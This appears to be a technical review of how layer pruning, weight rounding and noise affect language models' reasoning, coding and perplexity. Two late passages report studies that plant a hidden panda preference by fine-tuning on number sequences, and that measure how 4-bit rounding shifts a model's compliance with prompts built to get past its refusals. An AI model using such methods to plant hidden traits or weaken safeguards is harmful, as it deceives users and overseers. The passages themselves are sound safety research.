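Each layer of a transformer adds its result to a signal that passes through the whole network. If a layer adds little, the next layer receives nearly the same input with or without it. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) therefore measured the angle between the signal entering a block of layers and the signal leaving it, and deleted the block with the smallest angle. They then trained the model briefly on web text to repair the damage.

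As layers were removed, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge exam, stayed nearly flat and then dropped to the level of guessing. The drop came after 45–55% of the layers were removed in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the first generation of Qwen models. If all layers have weights of similar size, deleting 45% of them is a change of relative size 0.67, several times the noise that Qwen2.5-7B could tolerate. Healing improved MMLU scores only modestly and delayed the drop slightly.

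*ShortGPT* (2024), by Men and colleagues, reports a similar result with a related score. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the score as one minus the average cosine similarity between a layer's input and output, so a layer that barely changes the signal's direction scores close to zero. Deleting the lowest-scoring layers removed about 25% of the weights while keeping up to about 90% of the model's performance.

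These results conflict with Frantar and Alistarh's finding that later layers are more sensitive. They pruned two thirds of the layers in OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B, and accuracy was best when they left the last third alone. The results may differ because Frantar and Alistarh measured perplexity, which can change while a model's MMLU answers stay the same.

Scores on some other tests fall sooner than scores on MMLU. Gromov and colleagues found that removing any number of layers lowered scores on GSM8K, a school maths test, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a short passage. Later experiments removed one layer at a time. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) reports that deleting a critical layer cut maths accuracy by 60–80%, whereas the worst single deletion cut accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, by 10–30%. In *On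 the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026), single deletions badly damaged maths and coding but left news summarisation mostly intact.

### Why multi-step reasoning fails before knowledge

Gromov and colleagues suggest that the shallow layers store knowledge and the deeper ones carry out higher-level computation such as maths. Later results only partly support this. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* found that arithmetic failed after deleting a deep layer in Qwen but a layer near the middle in Llama. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that performance on a maths test was sensitive to deletions in both the early and middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

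A simpler explanation, as with noise, is that small losses at each step compound over a long problem, but this can't fully explain the failures, because the pruned models also failed at short sums. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* tested them on 200 sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and found that deleting layers damaged arithmetic as well as the longer chains of reasoning that depend on it.

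Multiple-choice scores can also miss damage from removing weights, as they did for noisy models. The maths test in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers* was multiple-choice, and deleting an early layer lowered accuracy by at most 6 points.

### Pruning models that reason at length

Many current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which makes them a harder test for pruning. Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, applied SparseGPT to several of these models without retraining. They suspected that web text was the wrong calibration data, because most of a reasoning model's input is its own earlier reasoning. So they compared web text with a mix of problems and the unpruned model's reasoning about them.

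In each pair below, the first score comes from web text and the second from the model's own reasoning. MATH-500 is a set of 500 maths problems, AIME 2025 has 30 competition problems, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Model and test | Unpruned | 30% sparsity | 40% sparsity | 50% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH-500 | 90.6% | 82.2 / 88.0 | 34.6 / 85.8 | – / 64.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 97.2% | 95.0 / 97.0 | 95.8 / 97.0 | 83.0 / 96.2 |
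| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 70.0 / 66.7 | 50.0 / 66.7 | 30.0 / 60.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 93.6% | 90.4 / 93.4 | 89.0 / 91.2 | 74.4 / 90.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, LiveCodeBench | 37.4% | 33.5 / 36.1 | 27.3 / 33.3 | 9.9 / 28.3 |

With half its weights removed using the better calibration text, Qwen3-14B scored 1 point lower on MATH-500, a difference of five problems, which is too small to distinguish from chance. It solved two fewer of the 30 AIME problems. The 7-billion-weight model lost 4% of its maths score and 24% of its coding score at the same sparsity.

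Removing half the weights changes them by a relative size of at least 0.27 if they follow a bell curve. Random noise with an estimated relative size of 0.25 halved the coding score of the closely related Qwen2.5-7B. The two results come from different coding tests, but carefully chosen deletions seem to do less harm than noise of the same size.

Researchers still disagree about which calibration text is best. *OBC-Prune* (2026), which proposes a new way of choosing it, used Wanda to remove 40% of the weights from a 7-billion-weight reasoning model that had scored 88.6% on MATH-500. The pruned model scored between 63.4% and 86.2%, depending on the calibration text. Text from the method that Lucas and colleagues proposed gave the lowest score, below ordinary web text.

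Heavy pruning also made the models slower. At 50% sparsity with web text, the 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model took 135 minutes to run MATH-500, up from 23, because it wrote far more before answering. Nguyen, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, asked whether such models had lost the ability to reason or only the ability to finish.

One test used maths problems that the unpruned 7-billion-weight model had solved. At 50% sparsity, the pruned copy got 91.7% of them right, ran out of space before answering 3.8% and gave wrong answers to 4.5%. At 60%, it got 77.8% right, ran out of space on 16.8% and gave wrong answers to 5.4%. Nearly all the additional failures at 60% came from running out of space.

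Raising the token limit from about 16,000 to 65,000 barely helped, since the models were repeating themselves. Nguyen and colleagues gave each model the start of a correct solution, up to a point where the answer was already settled, and let it continue. A paragraph that repeated earlier material led to another repeat 3% of the time in the unpruned model and 28% of the time at 50% sparsity. Yet when given the unpruned model's complete reasoning, models at up to 60% sparsity still assigned a high probability to stopping where the unpruned model had stopped. At 70% sparsity, that probability fell to about 4% in the 7-billion-weight model.

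The evidence that reasoning itself survives is weaker than the evidence about looping. At 60% sparsity, 41% of the unfinished attempts on this maths test already contained the right answer. If that share holds for the problems the original model had solved, about 7 of the 22 points lost would come from attempts that found the right answer but never gave it as the final answer. For most of the other lost points, the right answer had not appeared in the attempt.

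Attempts to repair pruned models have recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues computed the average difference between the model's internal state when it went on to finish and when it went on to loop, then added that difference at every step to push the model towards finishing. For the 14-billion-weight DeepSeek model with 60% of its weights removed, this raised average accuracy over three tests from 44.0% to 47.1%, compared with 71.9% for the original. Retraining the same pruned model with an adapter that changed only the surviving weights helped more, raising its LiveCodeBench score from 37.6% to 51.8%, compared with 73.2% for the original.

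### Whether the removed weights were useless

A network that works without half its weights may still have been using them before they were removed. In the two-input example, either weight can be removed if the other is adjusted to compensate, but removing both destroys the output. Whether a weight can be removed depends on which others remain, so a network can have many removable weights even if few of them are useless. If most weights did nothing, deleting weights at random would be nearly harmless, but in the 1989 experiment it ruined the network's performance.

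Some weights also seem useless only because the test misses the damage from removing them. Llama-2-70B kept its accuracy after Wanda deleted half its weights, but its perplexity rose from 3.12 to 3.98, an increase of about 0.24 nats in average loss per token. Gromov and colleagues found the same pattern in models they fine-tuned after removing layers. Loss on web text rose with every layer removed, while MMLU accuracy stayed flat. Damage to performance on rare kinds of examples is even harder to detect in an average.

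Comparing calibration texts gives more direct evidence. Lucas and colleagues removed the same number of weights from the same 7-billion-weight model using two different calibration texts, and the pruned model scored 74.4% on maths with web text and 90.0% with the other. Many deletions that looked harmless on web text must have mattered for reasoning.

A few parts of a network seem to be almost unnecessary. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* looked at attention heads that give most of their attention to the marker at the start of the text, which holds little information. Deleting any one of these heads left scores near their original level, while deleting other heads sometimes lowered accuracy. In earlier work on a digit-reading network with 10,000 weights, Le Cun and colleagues removed the entire second-to-last layer, which held half the weights. The network then misread slightly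 fewer test digits than before, even though its squared error on the training set rose tenfold.

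## Rounding weights to fewer bits

Quantization rounds weights to a small number of allowed values, called levels. It moves nearly every weight a short distance, whereas pruning sets some weights to zero. Using b bits per weight allows 2ᵇ levels, which is 256 at 8 bits, 16 at 4 bits and 4 at 2 bits. Developers usually release open language models with 16-bit weights, so an 8-bit copy takes half the memory and a 4-bit copy about a quarter. Because rounding saves so much memory, engineers have tested rounded copies of many models.

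### Step size and rounding error

The distance between neighbouring levels is the step, written Δ. In the scheme that Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, start from, the program finds the largest weight in a block, ignoring signs, and sets

Δ = largest weight / 2ᵇ⁻¹

The program divides each weight by a step size Δ, rounds the result to a whole number and stores it. To run the network, it multiplies the stored number by Δ. With 4 bits and a largest weight of 0.08, Δ is 0.01, so the program stores a weight of 0.0234 as 2 and reads it back as 0.02.

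Rounding a weight to the nearest level moves it by at most half the step size Δ. If the weights are spread evenly within each step, the error is equally likely to be anywhere between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, so its mean square is Δ²/12 and its standard deviation is Δ/√12. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this approximation to Bennett (1948) and notes that it requires many levels.

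Suppose the weights follow a bell curve and the largest is four standard deviations from zero. The step is then 8/2ᵇ standard deviations, and

relative size of the error ≈ 8 / (2ᵇ · √12) ≈ 2.3 / 2ᵇ

Each bit removed doubles the rounding error. The table's last column gives the scale of random noise that would move the weights as far as the rounding does, again assuming a typical weight of 0.02.

| Bits | Step, in standard deviations | Relative size of the error | Weights that become zero | Noise scale of equal length |
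|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.03 | 0.009 | 1% | 0.0002 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 20% | 0.003 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.29 | 38% | 0.006 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.58 | 68% | 0.012 |

Two bits allow only four levels, but a direct calculation for normally distributed weights also gives 0.58. At this precision, rounding is a kind of pruning, since it sets two thirds of the weights to zero.

Judged only by the length of the weight change, 4-bit rounding matches the noise that measurably lowered Qwen2.5-7B's coding score, and 3-bit rounding matches the noise that reduced the score almost to zero. Good 3-bit copies do much better than that, partly because their rounding errors are smaller than this estimate assumes and partly because the errors fall where they do less harm.

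### How real methods reduce the damage

With one scale for a whole matrix, the largest weight sets the rounding step for all the others. If a single weight were 20 standard deviations from zero, the 4-bit step would be 2.5 standard deviations, and about four fifths of the weights would become zero. Most current methods therefore give each group of 32 to 128 weights its own scale, so an outlier harms only its own group. The largest of 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve is typically only about 2.6 standard deviations from zero, so grouping reduces the relative error at 4 bits from 0.14 to about 0.09.

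Storing a 16-bit scale for every 64 weights adds a quarter of a bit per weight. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer (2022) found in *The case for 4-bit precision* that, in 4-bit Pythia models, shrinking the blocks that share a scale from 1,024 weights to 64 improved scores almost as much as a fifth bit per weight would have.

As in pruning, the harm from an error also depends on the input that the weight multiplies. Lin and colleagues rounded OPT-6.7B to 3 bits, which raised its perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. They then kept 1% of the channels at 16 bits, where a channel is all the weights that multiply one input. Keeping the channels with the largest inputs lowered perplexity to 11.39. Keeping those with the largest weights lowered it only to 22.37, and keeping random channels gave 24.23, no better than rounding every channel.

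Mixing 16-bit and 3-bit weights in one matrix is awkward for hardware, so AWQ instead protects the important channels by multiplying their weights by a factor such as 2 before rounding and dividing the matching inputs by the same factor. Apart from rounding, the network computes the same function. The rounding step barely changes, because the largest weight in a group seldom belongs to an important channel. The error therefore stays about the same size while the weights double, which roughly halves the channel's relative error. With a factor of 2 for the top 1% of channels, perplexity was 11.92. A factor of 4 was slightly worse, at 12.36, because it enlarged the step for many other weights. Searching for the best factor for every channel gave 11.39, as good as keeping the top 1% at 16 bits.

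*GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) instead makes the errors offset one another. It rounds a layer's weights one column at a time, and after each column it adjusts the weights not yet rounded to compensate, much as SparseGPT does after deleting weights. For two equally strong inputs with correlation ρ, if rounding lowers the first weight by e, GPTQ adds ρ · e to the second.

Suppose both weights are 0.28, the step is 0.2, and the two inputs always have the same value x, so ρ is 1. Rounding each weight to the nearest level gives 0.2 and 0.2, and the output drops from 0.56x to 0.40x. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0.2, adds the missing 0.08 to the second and rounds the resulting 0.36 to 0.4. The output is then 0.60x, and the error is a quarter of that from nearest rounding. The weights have moved further than under nearest rounding, because the second one went from 0.28 to 0.4.

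Frantar and colleagues applied GPTQ to models with about 175 billion weights. They reported little increase in perplexity at 3 or 4 bits per weight, whereas nearest rounding had preserved accuracy at that scale only down to 8 bits.

### Where scores hold and where they break

Dettmers and Zettlemoyer's 2022 study made 4 bits a popular choice, but it compared models at equal memory, such as one with 60 billion weights at 4 bits and one with 30 billion at 8 bits. In more than 35,000 experiments on models with between 19 million and 176 billion weights, 4 bits gave the highest scores for a given amount of memory in almost every case. At 3 bits the trend reversed, and the largest OPT and Pythia models scored close to chance.

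A 4-bit copy can be the best model for its size and still perform worse than the 16-bit original. The study's four tests also involved only filling in a missing word or choosing between options, and long answers are a harder test of a rounded model.

Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) tested models that write out their reasoning in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*. The table gives average scores for two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion weights, on six reasoning tests (maths, science, coding and mixed problems) and three general tests. HQQ is another rounding method that needs no sample text.

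| Model and method | Reasoning, 4 bits | Reasoning, 3 bits | General, 4 bits | General, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B** (16-bit: 72.5 reasoning, 63.7 general) | | | | |
| Nearest | 61.2 | – | 65.3 | – |
| GPTQ | 71.6 | 67.1 | 60.7 | 61.0 |
| AWQ | 73.2 | 45.7 | 63.3 | 60.3 |
| HQQ | 70.7 | 55.4 | 62.3 | 62.7 |
| **Qwen3-30B** (16-bit: 74.8 reasoning, 73.0 general) | | | | |
| Nearest | 75.6 | – | 72.3 | – |
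| GPTQ | 74.6 | 74.7 | 73.0 | 71.3 |
| AWQ | 74.1 | 68.4 | 71.7 | 68.7 |
| HQQ | 77.3 | 64.4 | 73.3 | 70.7 |

Each test had 100 questions, except a competition maths test with 30, so a reasoning average has a standard error of nearly 2 points. The differences among the careful 4-bit methods are therefore mostly noise. The smaller model's collapse under AWQ and HQQ at 3 bits is clearly real, though it barely shows up on the general tests.

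Coding was among the most sensitive skills. Qwen3-4B solved 92% of the problems in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Nearest rounding to 4 bits cut this to 65%, while four more careful methods kept it between 89% and 94%. At 3 bits, scores with those four methods ranged from 41% to 91%. Kim's programming tests also showed that results depend on the method as well as the number of bits.

Rounded models also write more, as heavily pruned ones do. Depending on the method, Qwen3-4B's reasoning was 5–43% longer at 4 bits and 25–292% longer at 3 bits. On one test, the 4-bit copy produced each token faster than the original but took longer overall, at 292 seconds compared with 285.

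*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found a similar drop between 4 and 3 bits in another reasoning model. The model's average score over five tests was 63.5% at 16 bits, 62–65% at 4 bits and 56–57% at 3 bits. Much of the loss was in competition maths, where the score fell from 45.6% to 30.0% at 3 bits.

Rounding weights to 4 bits can still reduce performance. *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (2026) reports a noticeable drop for most methods when only the weights of Llama-3.1-8B and openPangu-7B were rounded to 4 bits. Microscaling formats restrict the scale of each block to a power of two, which may explain part of the loss. Kaya (2026) compared formats in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* and found that a microscaling format reduced likelihood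 the most in all three models tested. In Qwen2.5-3B, that format raised loss per token by 0.27 nats, compared with 0.14 for ordinary 4-bit rounding in groups of 64 and 0.11 in groups of 32.

Rounding causes larger losses on long inputs. In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) tested five Llama and Qwen models on finding facts in long texts, checking claims about novels, and writing biographies and stories. Two 8-bit methods lowered scores by 0.2 and 0.8 points on average. At 4 bits, AWQ lowered them by 1.8 points, GPTQ by 2.7 and NF4 by 6.9. NF4, the default 4-bit format in some popular software, spaces its allowed values more closely near zero, where most weights are.

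These averages hide some severe failures. On a multilingual test of finding facts in texts of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-70B lost 59 points under NF4, while the similarly sized Qwen2.5-72B gained 0.6. The losses at 4 bits grew with text length and were larger in languages other than English. Llama-3.1-70B also lost 11.1 points on the questions about novels when Mekala and colleagues rounded it to 8 bits with GPTQ, although its retrieval scores didn't show a similar decline.

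Below 3 bits, ordinary rounding usually breaks models of moderate size. In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (Masud and Shefa, 2026), a Qwen2.5-7B model quantized with HQQ behaved normally at 8 bits and stayed fluent at 4. At 3 bits it gave noticeably worse answers to simple questions, and at 2 bits it produced strings that weren't words.

### Training that anticipates rounding

Unlike the methods so far, which round a finished network, quantization-aware training lets the network adapt to the rounding. The training program keeps a precise copy of the weights, rounds them at every step and calculates the loss with the rounded values. A tiny change to a weight usually leaves its rounded value unchanged, so the calculated slope of the loss is zero and training can't use it to improve the weight. The usual solution, called the straight-through estimator, calculates the slope at the rounded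 weights and applies it to the precise ones as though no rounding had happened. Training then adjusts the precise weights until their rounded versions work well together.

Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?*, compared two ways of training a model with its weights rounded to 3 bits. In one, the rounded model learned from worked solutions to maths problems. In the other, called distillation, it learned to reproduce the probabilities that its 16-bit original gave to each possible next token. The table shows average scores on three maths tests.

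| Version | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 82.9 | 63.6 |
| 3 bits, nearest rounding | 0.8 | 10.4 |
| 3 bits, trained on worked solutions | 61.5 | 53.1 |
| 3 bits, trained by distillation | 73.6 | 55.5 |

Training recovered most of what the models lost to nearest rounding, but both still lost 8 to 9 points. Lv and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, directly to the smaller model after nearest rounding. It had no effect (10.8) because the model almost never produced a correct answer to reward.

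Nearest rounding is a weak baseline, however. On MATH-500, the 1.5-billion-weight model scored 84.4% before rounding and 15.0% after nearest rounding to 3 bits. It scored about 71.6% with GPTQ, which involves no training, and 76.2% with distillation starting from nearest rounding. Better rounding alone therefore recovered most of the lost accuracy, and the distilled model scored a few points higher.

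Training can also reduce the looping that rounding causes. *Right On Q* (2026) trained low-precision models on text that they had generated themselves. After this training, a 2-bit Qwen3-1.7B gave repetitive wrong answers to only 2.4% of MATH-500 questions, while the 16-bit original gave none. Having fewer of these errors accounted for most of the gain over the workflow that Lv and colleagues proposed.

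Some developers now release large models in low precision from the start. OpenAI rounded most of the weights in its gpt-oss models (2025) to MXFP4, a format of about 4.25 bits per weight, during the last stage of training and released the models in that form. Moonshot AI also used quantization-aware training for Kimi K2 Thinking (2025) and reported the model's test scores at 4 bits. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 (2024) largely in 8-bit arithmetic and released 8-bit weights.

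These releases are good evidence that a very capable network can work with coarse weights, but weak evidence of how much rounding a network can tolerate after training. The developers published no more precise original for comparison, and they had already adapted the weights to rounding during training. If a rounded copy needs further training to recover its skills, the rounding still caused a loss.

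### Rounding compared with random noise

Rounding differs from random noise most obviously in its largest errors. Nearest rounding moves no weight by more than 1.73 times the standard deviation of the error, while Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation moves about 8% of the weights further than that. The arrangement of the errors across the weights matters much more to whether rounding results can stand in for the effect of noise, because the harm depends on how the errors combine.

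Nearest rounding makes each weight's error as small as possible but does not account for how the errors combine. *Up or Down?* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two weights whose errors a and b raise the loss in proportion to a² + b² + ab. That sum is 0.03 if both errors are 0.1, but 0.01 if one is 0.1 and the other is −0.1.

They tested the idea on ResNet18, an image-recognition network that scores 69.68% on ImageNet at full precision. First they rounded only the first layer to 4 bits:

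| Rounding of the first layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nearest level | 52.29% |
| Random choice of up or down, average of 100 tries | 52.06% |
| Best of the 100 random tries | 63.06% |
| Every weight up, or every weight down | 0.10% |
| Combination chosen by Nagel's method | 69.58% |

The random choices favoured the nearer level but sometimes took the further one. If the weights are spread evenly within each step, this makes the weight change about 41% longer than nearest rounding does, yet 48 of the 100 random tries beat nearest rounding. Nearest rounding thus did no better than a random draw, while deliberately choosing which weights to round up and which to round down removed almost all the damage. With every layer rounded to 4 bits, nearest rounding scored 23.99% and the deliberate choices scored 68.60%.

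A network that survives arranged rounding may therefore fail under random noise of the same length. Results for language models support this only roughly, because they come from different models and tests. Lv's nearest rounding to 3 bits, in groups of 128, changes the weights by a relative size of about 0.27 if they follow a bell curve. It reduced Qwen3-4B's maths scores to almost nothing, and noise of about the same estimated size removed most of Qwen2.5-7B's coding score. In Lian's tests, however, Qwen3-4B kept 67.1 of its original 72.5 points on reasoning after arranged rounding to 3 bits with GPTQ.

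Kaya, Gong and colleagues (2024) added noise of the same overall size as the error from ordinary rounding to several families of language models. Noise and rounding had similar effects on general performance in some families and different effects in others. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a reason for such differences. It explains that a small error can do a lot of harm if it lines up with the inputs that a task produces, while later layers can weaken a larger error so that it does little.

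*Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) found that most of the code-writing models it tested withstood more added noise after their weights were rounded, although the original CodeGen-2B withstood more than its rounded copy. This result doesn't fit well with the idea that rounding, like noise, uses up part of a network's tolerance. One possible reason for the improvement is that small noise has no effect if the software rounds the weights to the same levels again afterwards.

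Rounding errors of nearly equal size can also push the same behavior in opposite directions. Masud and Shefa gave Qwen2.5-7B a hidden preference for pandas by fine-tuning it on number sequences from a model that had been told to like pandas. They measured the preference as the gap between this model's probability of naming the panda as its favourite animal and that of a neutrally trained model. At 4 bits, HQQ raised the gap to about 1.3 times its original size and NF4 cut it to about 0.3 times, although the two methods' errors were within 4% of each other in size. When HQQ's errors were shuffled within each group of 64 weights, the gap ranged from 0.2 to 1.6 times its original size. When the fine-tuning text mentioned pandas openly, the preference hardly changed under either method.

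Kaya ran a similar test on refusal. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of prompts designed to get past its refusals, and its 4-bit copy complied with 34.8%. Shuffled rounding errors and Gaussian noise of the same size moved refusal by up to several percentage points in either direction, but the average shift was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real rounding error reversed the shift, and scaling the error changed behavior nearly in proportion.

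Training presumably left the weights at a point where the refusal rate still had a slope, so a small change could raise or lower it. At a minimum of the loss, by contrast, moving the weights in any direction raises the loss. With an error half the size of the real one, Llama's likelihood scores had barely changed, but it already complied 5.8 points less often.

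## How size and training change tolerance

Among the Qwen2.5 models, the larger ones had wider basins, meaning their weights could change more before the models lost capability. Tolerance to noise and rounding can also differ between models of the same size, depending on how much text they were trained on and how the training program adjusted their weights.

### Whether longer training helps

Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-2-style language model with 127 million weights on web text. As training went on, the basin, the region around the weights where the loss stays low, gradually widened. They attribute this to the randomness of training steps, which tends to steer a network towards flat regions. They suggest that training past the point where the loss stops improving could still make a model more robust.

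Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found nearly the opposite. They trained models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the trained weights. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models that had trained on more text. Perplexity probably understates the effect, because a given rise in loss multiplies perplexity by a fixed factor, so the increase is smaller in a well-trained model, whose perplexity starts lower.

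Without noise, the models kept improving as the amount of training text grew, but the perplexity of the noisy copies fell at first and then rose. The rise began earlier with more noise.

Fine-tuning had a similar effect on OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights. After instruction fine-tuning, a version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on school science questions. OLMo-7B showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

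The results for rounding also point towards growing sensitivity. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained models with 30 to 220 million weights on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens and rounded them with GPTQ. The resulting rise in loss followed the formula

rise in loss ≈ C · (Dᵃ / Nᵇ) · e^(−P/γ)

Here D is the number of training tokens, N is the number of weights, P is the number of bits per weight after rounding, and C, a, b and γ are constants fitted to the results. The constants a and b are similar, so the harm depends roughly on the number of tokens per weight. The second-order estimate predicts the exponential dependence on bits, because removing a bit doubles the rounding error and the loss rises with the square of the error.

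The number of training tokens per weight may also explain why OLMo-7B did not decline. At 3 trillion tokens, it had been trained on about 430 per weight, while OLMo-1B began to decline at around 2,500 per weight. A 7-billion-weight model would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach that ratio.

### Why more learning could make weights more delicate

Kumar and colleagues suggest that training a model on more data packs more information into each weight, so disturbing a weight does more harm. Springer and colleagues worked out a simple case in which this happens. Their network multiplies its input by two d × d matrices in turn, and training makes the product of the matrices match a target matrix. The network learns the target's components one at a time, starting with the strongest.

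Learning a component of strength s lowers the loss by s², but noise of scale γ on every weight disturbs that component and adds 2dγ²s to the average loss. Learning the component therefore makes noisy copies of the network worse when s is less than 2dγ².

With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, the dividing line is 0.5. A component of strength 0.8 lowers the loss by 0.64 and adds 0.40 through noise, for a net decrease of 0.24. One of strength 0.3 lowers the loss by 0.09 and adds 0.15, for a net increase of 0.06. Both components lower the noise-free network's loss, but its noisy copies would have a lower loss without the weaker one.

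Harder tasks may also reduce tolerance, for a similar reason. In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025), a network trained on the easier of two tasks kept its accuracy under much more weight noise than one trained on the harder task.

### What could reconcile the results

The studies may disagree because they cover different stretches of training. Chen's model was trained on about 160 tokens per weight, which is eight times a common rule of thumb but near the bottom of the range for Springer and colleagues' 30-million-weight models, about 130 to 4,300. If tolerance improves early in training and declines later, both findings could be right. However, Kumar's models were trained on about 7 to 870 tokens per weight, and at every model size, rounding did more harm as the amount of data increased.

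Growing weights can't explain the disagreement either. As weights grow, noise of a fixed scale becomes relatively smaller, which would make the basin look wider. But Springer and colleagues also used noise of a fixed scale, set by the spread of the weights before training, and still found growing sensitivity.

A more promising explanation is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Suppose the loss has curvature λ in some direction and the weights are a distance w from the minimum along it. The slope there is λw, so a step with learning rate η moves the weights to (1 − ηλ)w. If ηλ is greater than 2, each step overshoots and ends further from the minimum than it started. Training therefore can't settle where the curvature is above 2/η. That limit is 200 for a learning rate of 0.01 and 2,000 for a learning rate of 0.001.

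Training programs usually lower, or anneal, the learning rate towards the end of a run. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that this lets the network move into sharper regions of the loss landscape, where fine-tuning does more damage. Checkpoints from a single run, like those in Chen's comparison, may have been saved at different learning rates. Springer and colleagues removed this difference by training a separate model for each amount of text and annealing the learning rate to zero in every run.

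Annealing alone doesn't explain why sensitivity still grew with the amount of text in Springer's separate runs, but a longer run with the same schedule spends more steps at low learning rates, which may give the network more time to sharpen. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. They trained 60-million-weight models on 192 billion tokens and varied the share of the run spent annealing. Annealing for 20% of the run gave the lowest loss before fine-tuning, but 5%, the shortest share they tried, gave the best balance between learning new material and keeping old skills.

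This explanation is provisional. Rofin and colleagues note that nobody has definitively shown that language models follow the 2/η rule, because their training programs adapt the step size to each weight and usually process each text only once.

On balance, the evidence that sensitivity grows with training is stronger, because it comes from many separately trained models and from both noise and rounding. Scherlis and Belrose also found that the region around Pythia 31M shrank during training. But this doesn't make large modern models fragile. Llama-3-8B was trained on about 2,000 tokens per weight, and its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, still had a clear basin in Chen's tests.

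### Adding noise during training

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's 1997 method already trained networks whose weights could move without changing the outputs much. Chen and colleagues use a more direct method, which they call the Gaussian-augmented optimizer, or GO. At each training step, the program

1. draws a batch of text and fresh random noise with scale σ,
2. adds the noise to the weights and calculates the loss and its slopes,
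3. removes the noise and uses those slopes to update the original weights.

The network thus learns weights that work well on average under noise. Noise adds ½σ² tr(H) to the average loss in the second-order estimate, so this training lowers both the ordinary loss and the total curvature.

The one-rectifier network with weights w₁ and w₂ shows both the benefit and the cost. Its average loss under noise is

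(w₁w₂ − 1)² + σ²(w₁² + w₂²) + σ⁴

The middle term is 50 times larger for the weights (10, 0.1) than for (1, 1), so training with noise pushes the network towards the balanced version. This training also makes the output slightly too small, because noise adds less error when the weights are smaller. With σ = 0.1, the best product of the weights is 0.99 instead of 1, which slightly reduces accuracy without noise but improves it with noise.

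### Training against the worst direction

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* replaces the average over noise with the worst change of a limited length. The method, known as SAM, looks for the weights θ that solve

minimize over θ: max L(θ + ε), where ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

Finding the worst change at every step would take too much computation. SAM instead moves the weights a distance ρ straight uphill, using the slope for the current batch, and calculates the slope again there. It then uses this second slope to update the original weights. Each step therefore takes two forward and backward passes, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training. Watts and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that SAM reduces the total curvature when batches are very small, and the largest curvature when one batch contains the whole dataset.

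Chen and colleagues compared both methods with AdamW, a standard training method, on their 127-million-weight model. They also tried continuous dropout, which multiplies the signals inside the network by random factors near 1. The table shows the loss on web text after they added noise to the trained weights.

| Training method | No noise | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.02 | σ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (AdamW) | 3.05 | 3.13 | 3.68 | 6.08 |
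| GO, trained with σ = 0.01 | 3.11 | 3.13 | 3.19 | 3.36 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 3.06 | 3.13 | 3.47 | 5.20 |
| SAM, ρ = 1 | 3.08 | 3.12 | 3.32 | 4.08 |
| Continuous dropout, strength 0.4 | 3.23 | 3.24 | 3.30 | 3.46 |

At σ = 0.03, the ordinary model's perplexity rose from about 21 to 437, while the GO model's rose from 22 to 29. These noise scales aren't comparable with those for Qwen2.5-7B, which failed at σ = 0.006, because typical weights may be much larger in the small model.

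Training for tolerance helped only when the noise was large. At σ = 0.01, the ordinary and GO models had the same loss, and with less noise the ordinary model's loss was lower. The continuous dropout model's loss rose least at σ = 0.03, but it was so high without noise that the GO model still had a lower loss.

GO needs only one pass per step, like ordinary training, but it learns more slowly. The models in the table trained for 40,000 steps. In a run of 300,000 steps, GO's loss without noise was 2.97, compared with 2.94 for ordinary training. GO scored higher on four of six benchmark measures and lower on the other two. Three of the four gains were on tests where both models scored near or below chance, so they are weak evidence about capability.

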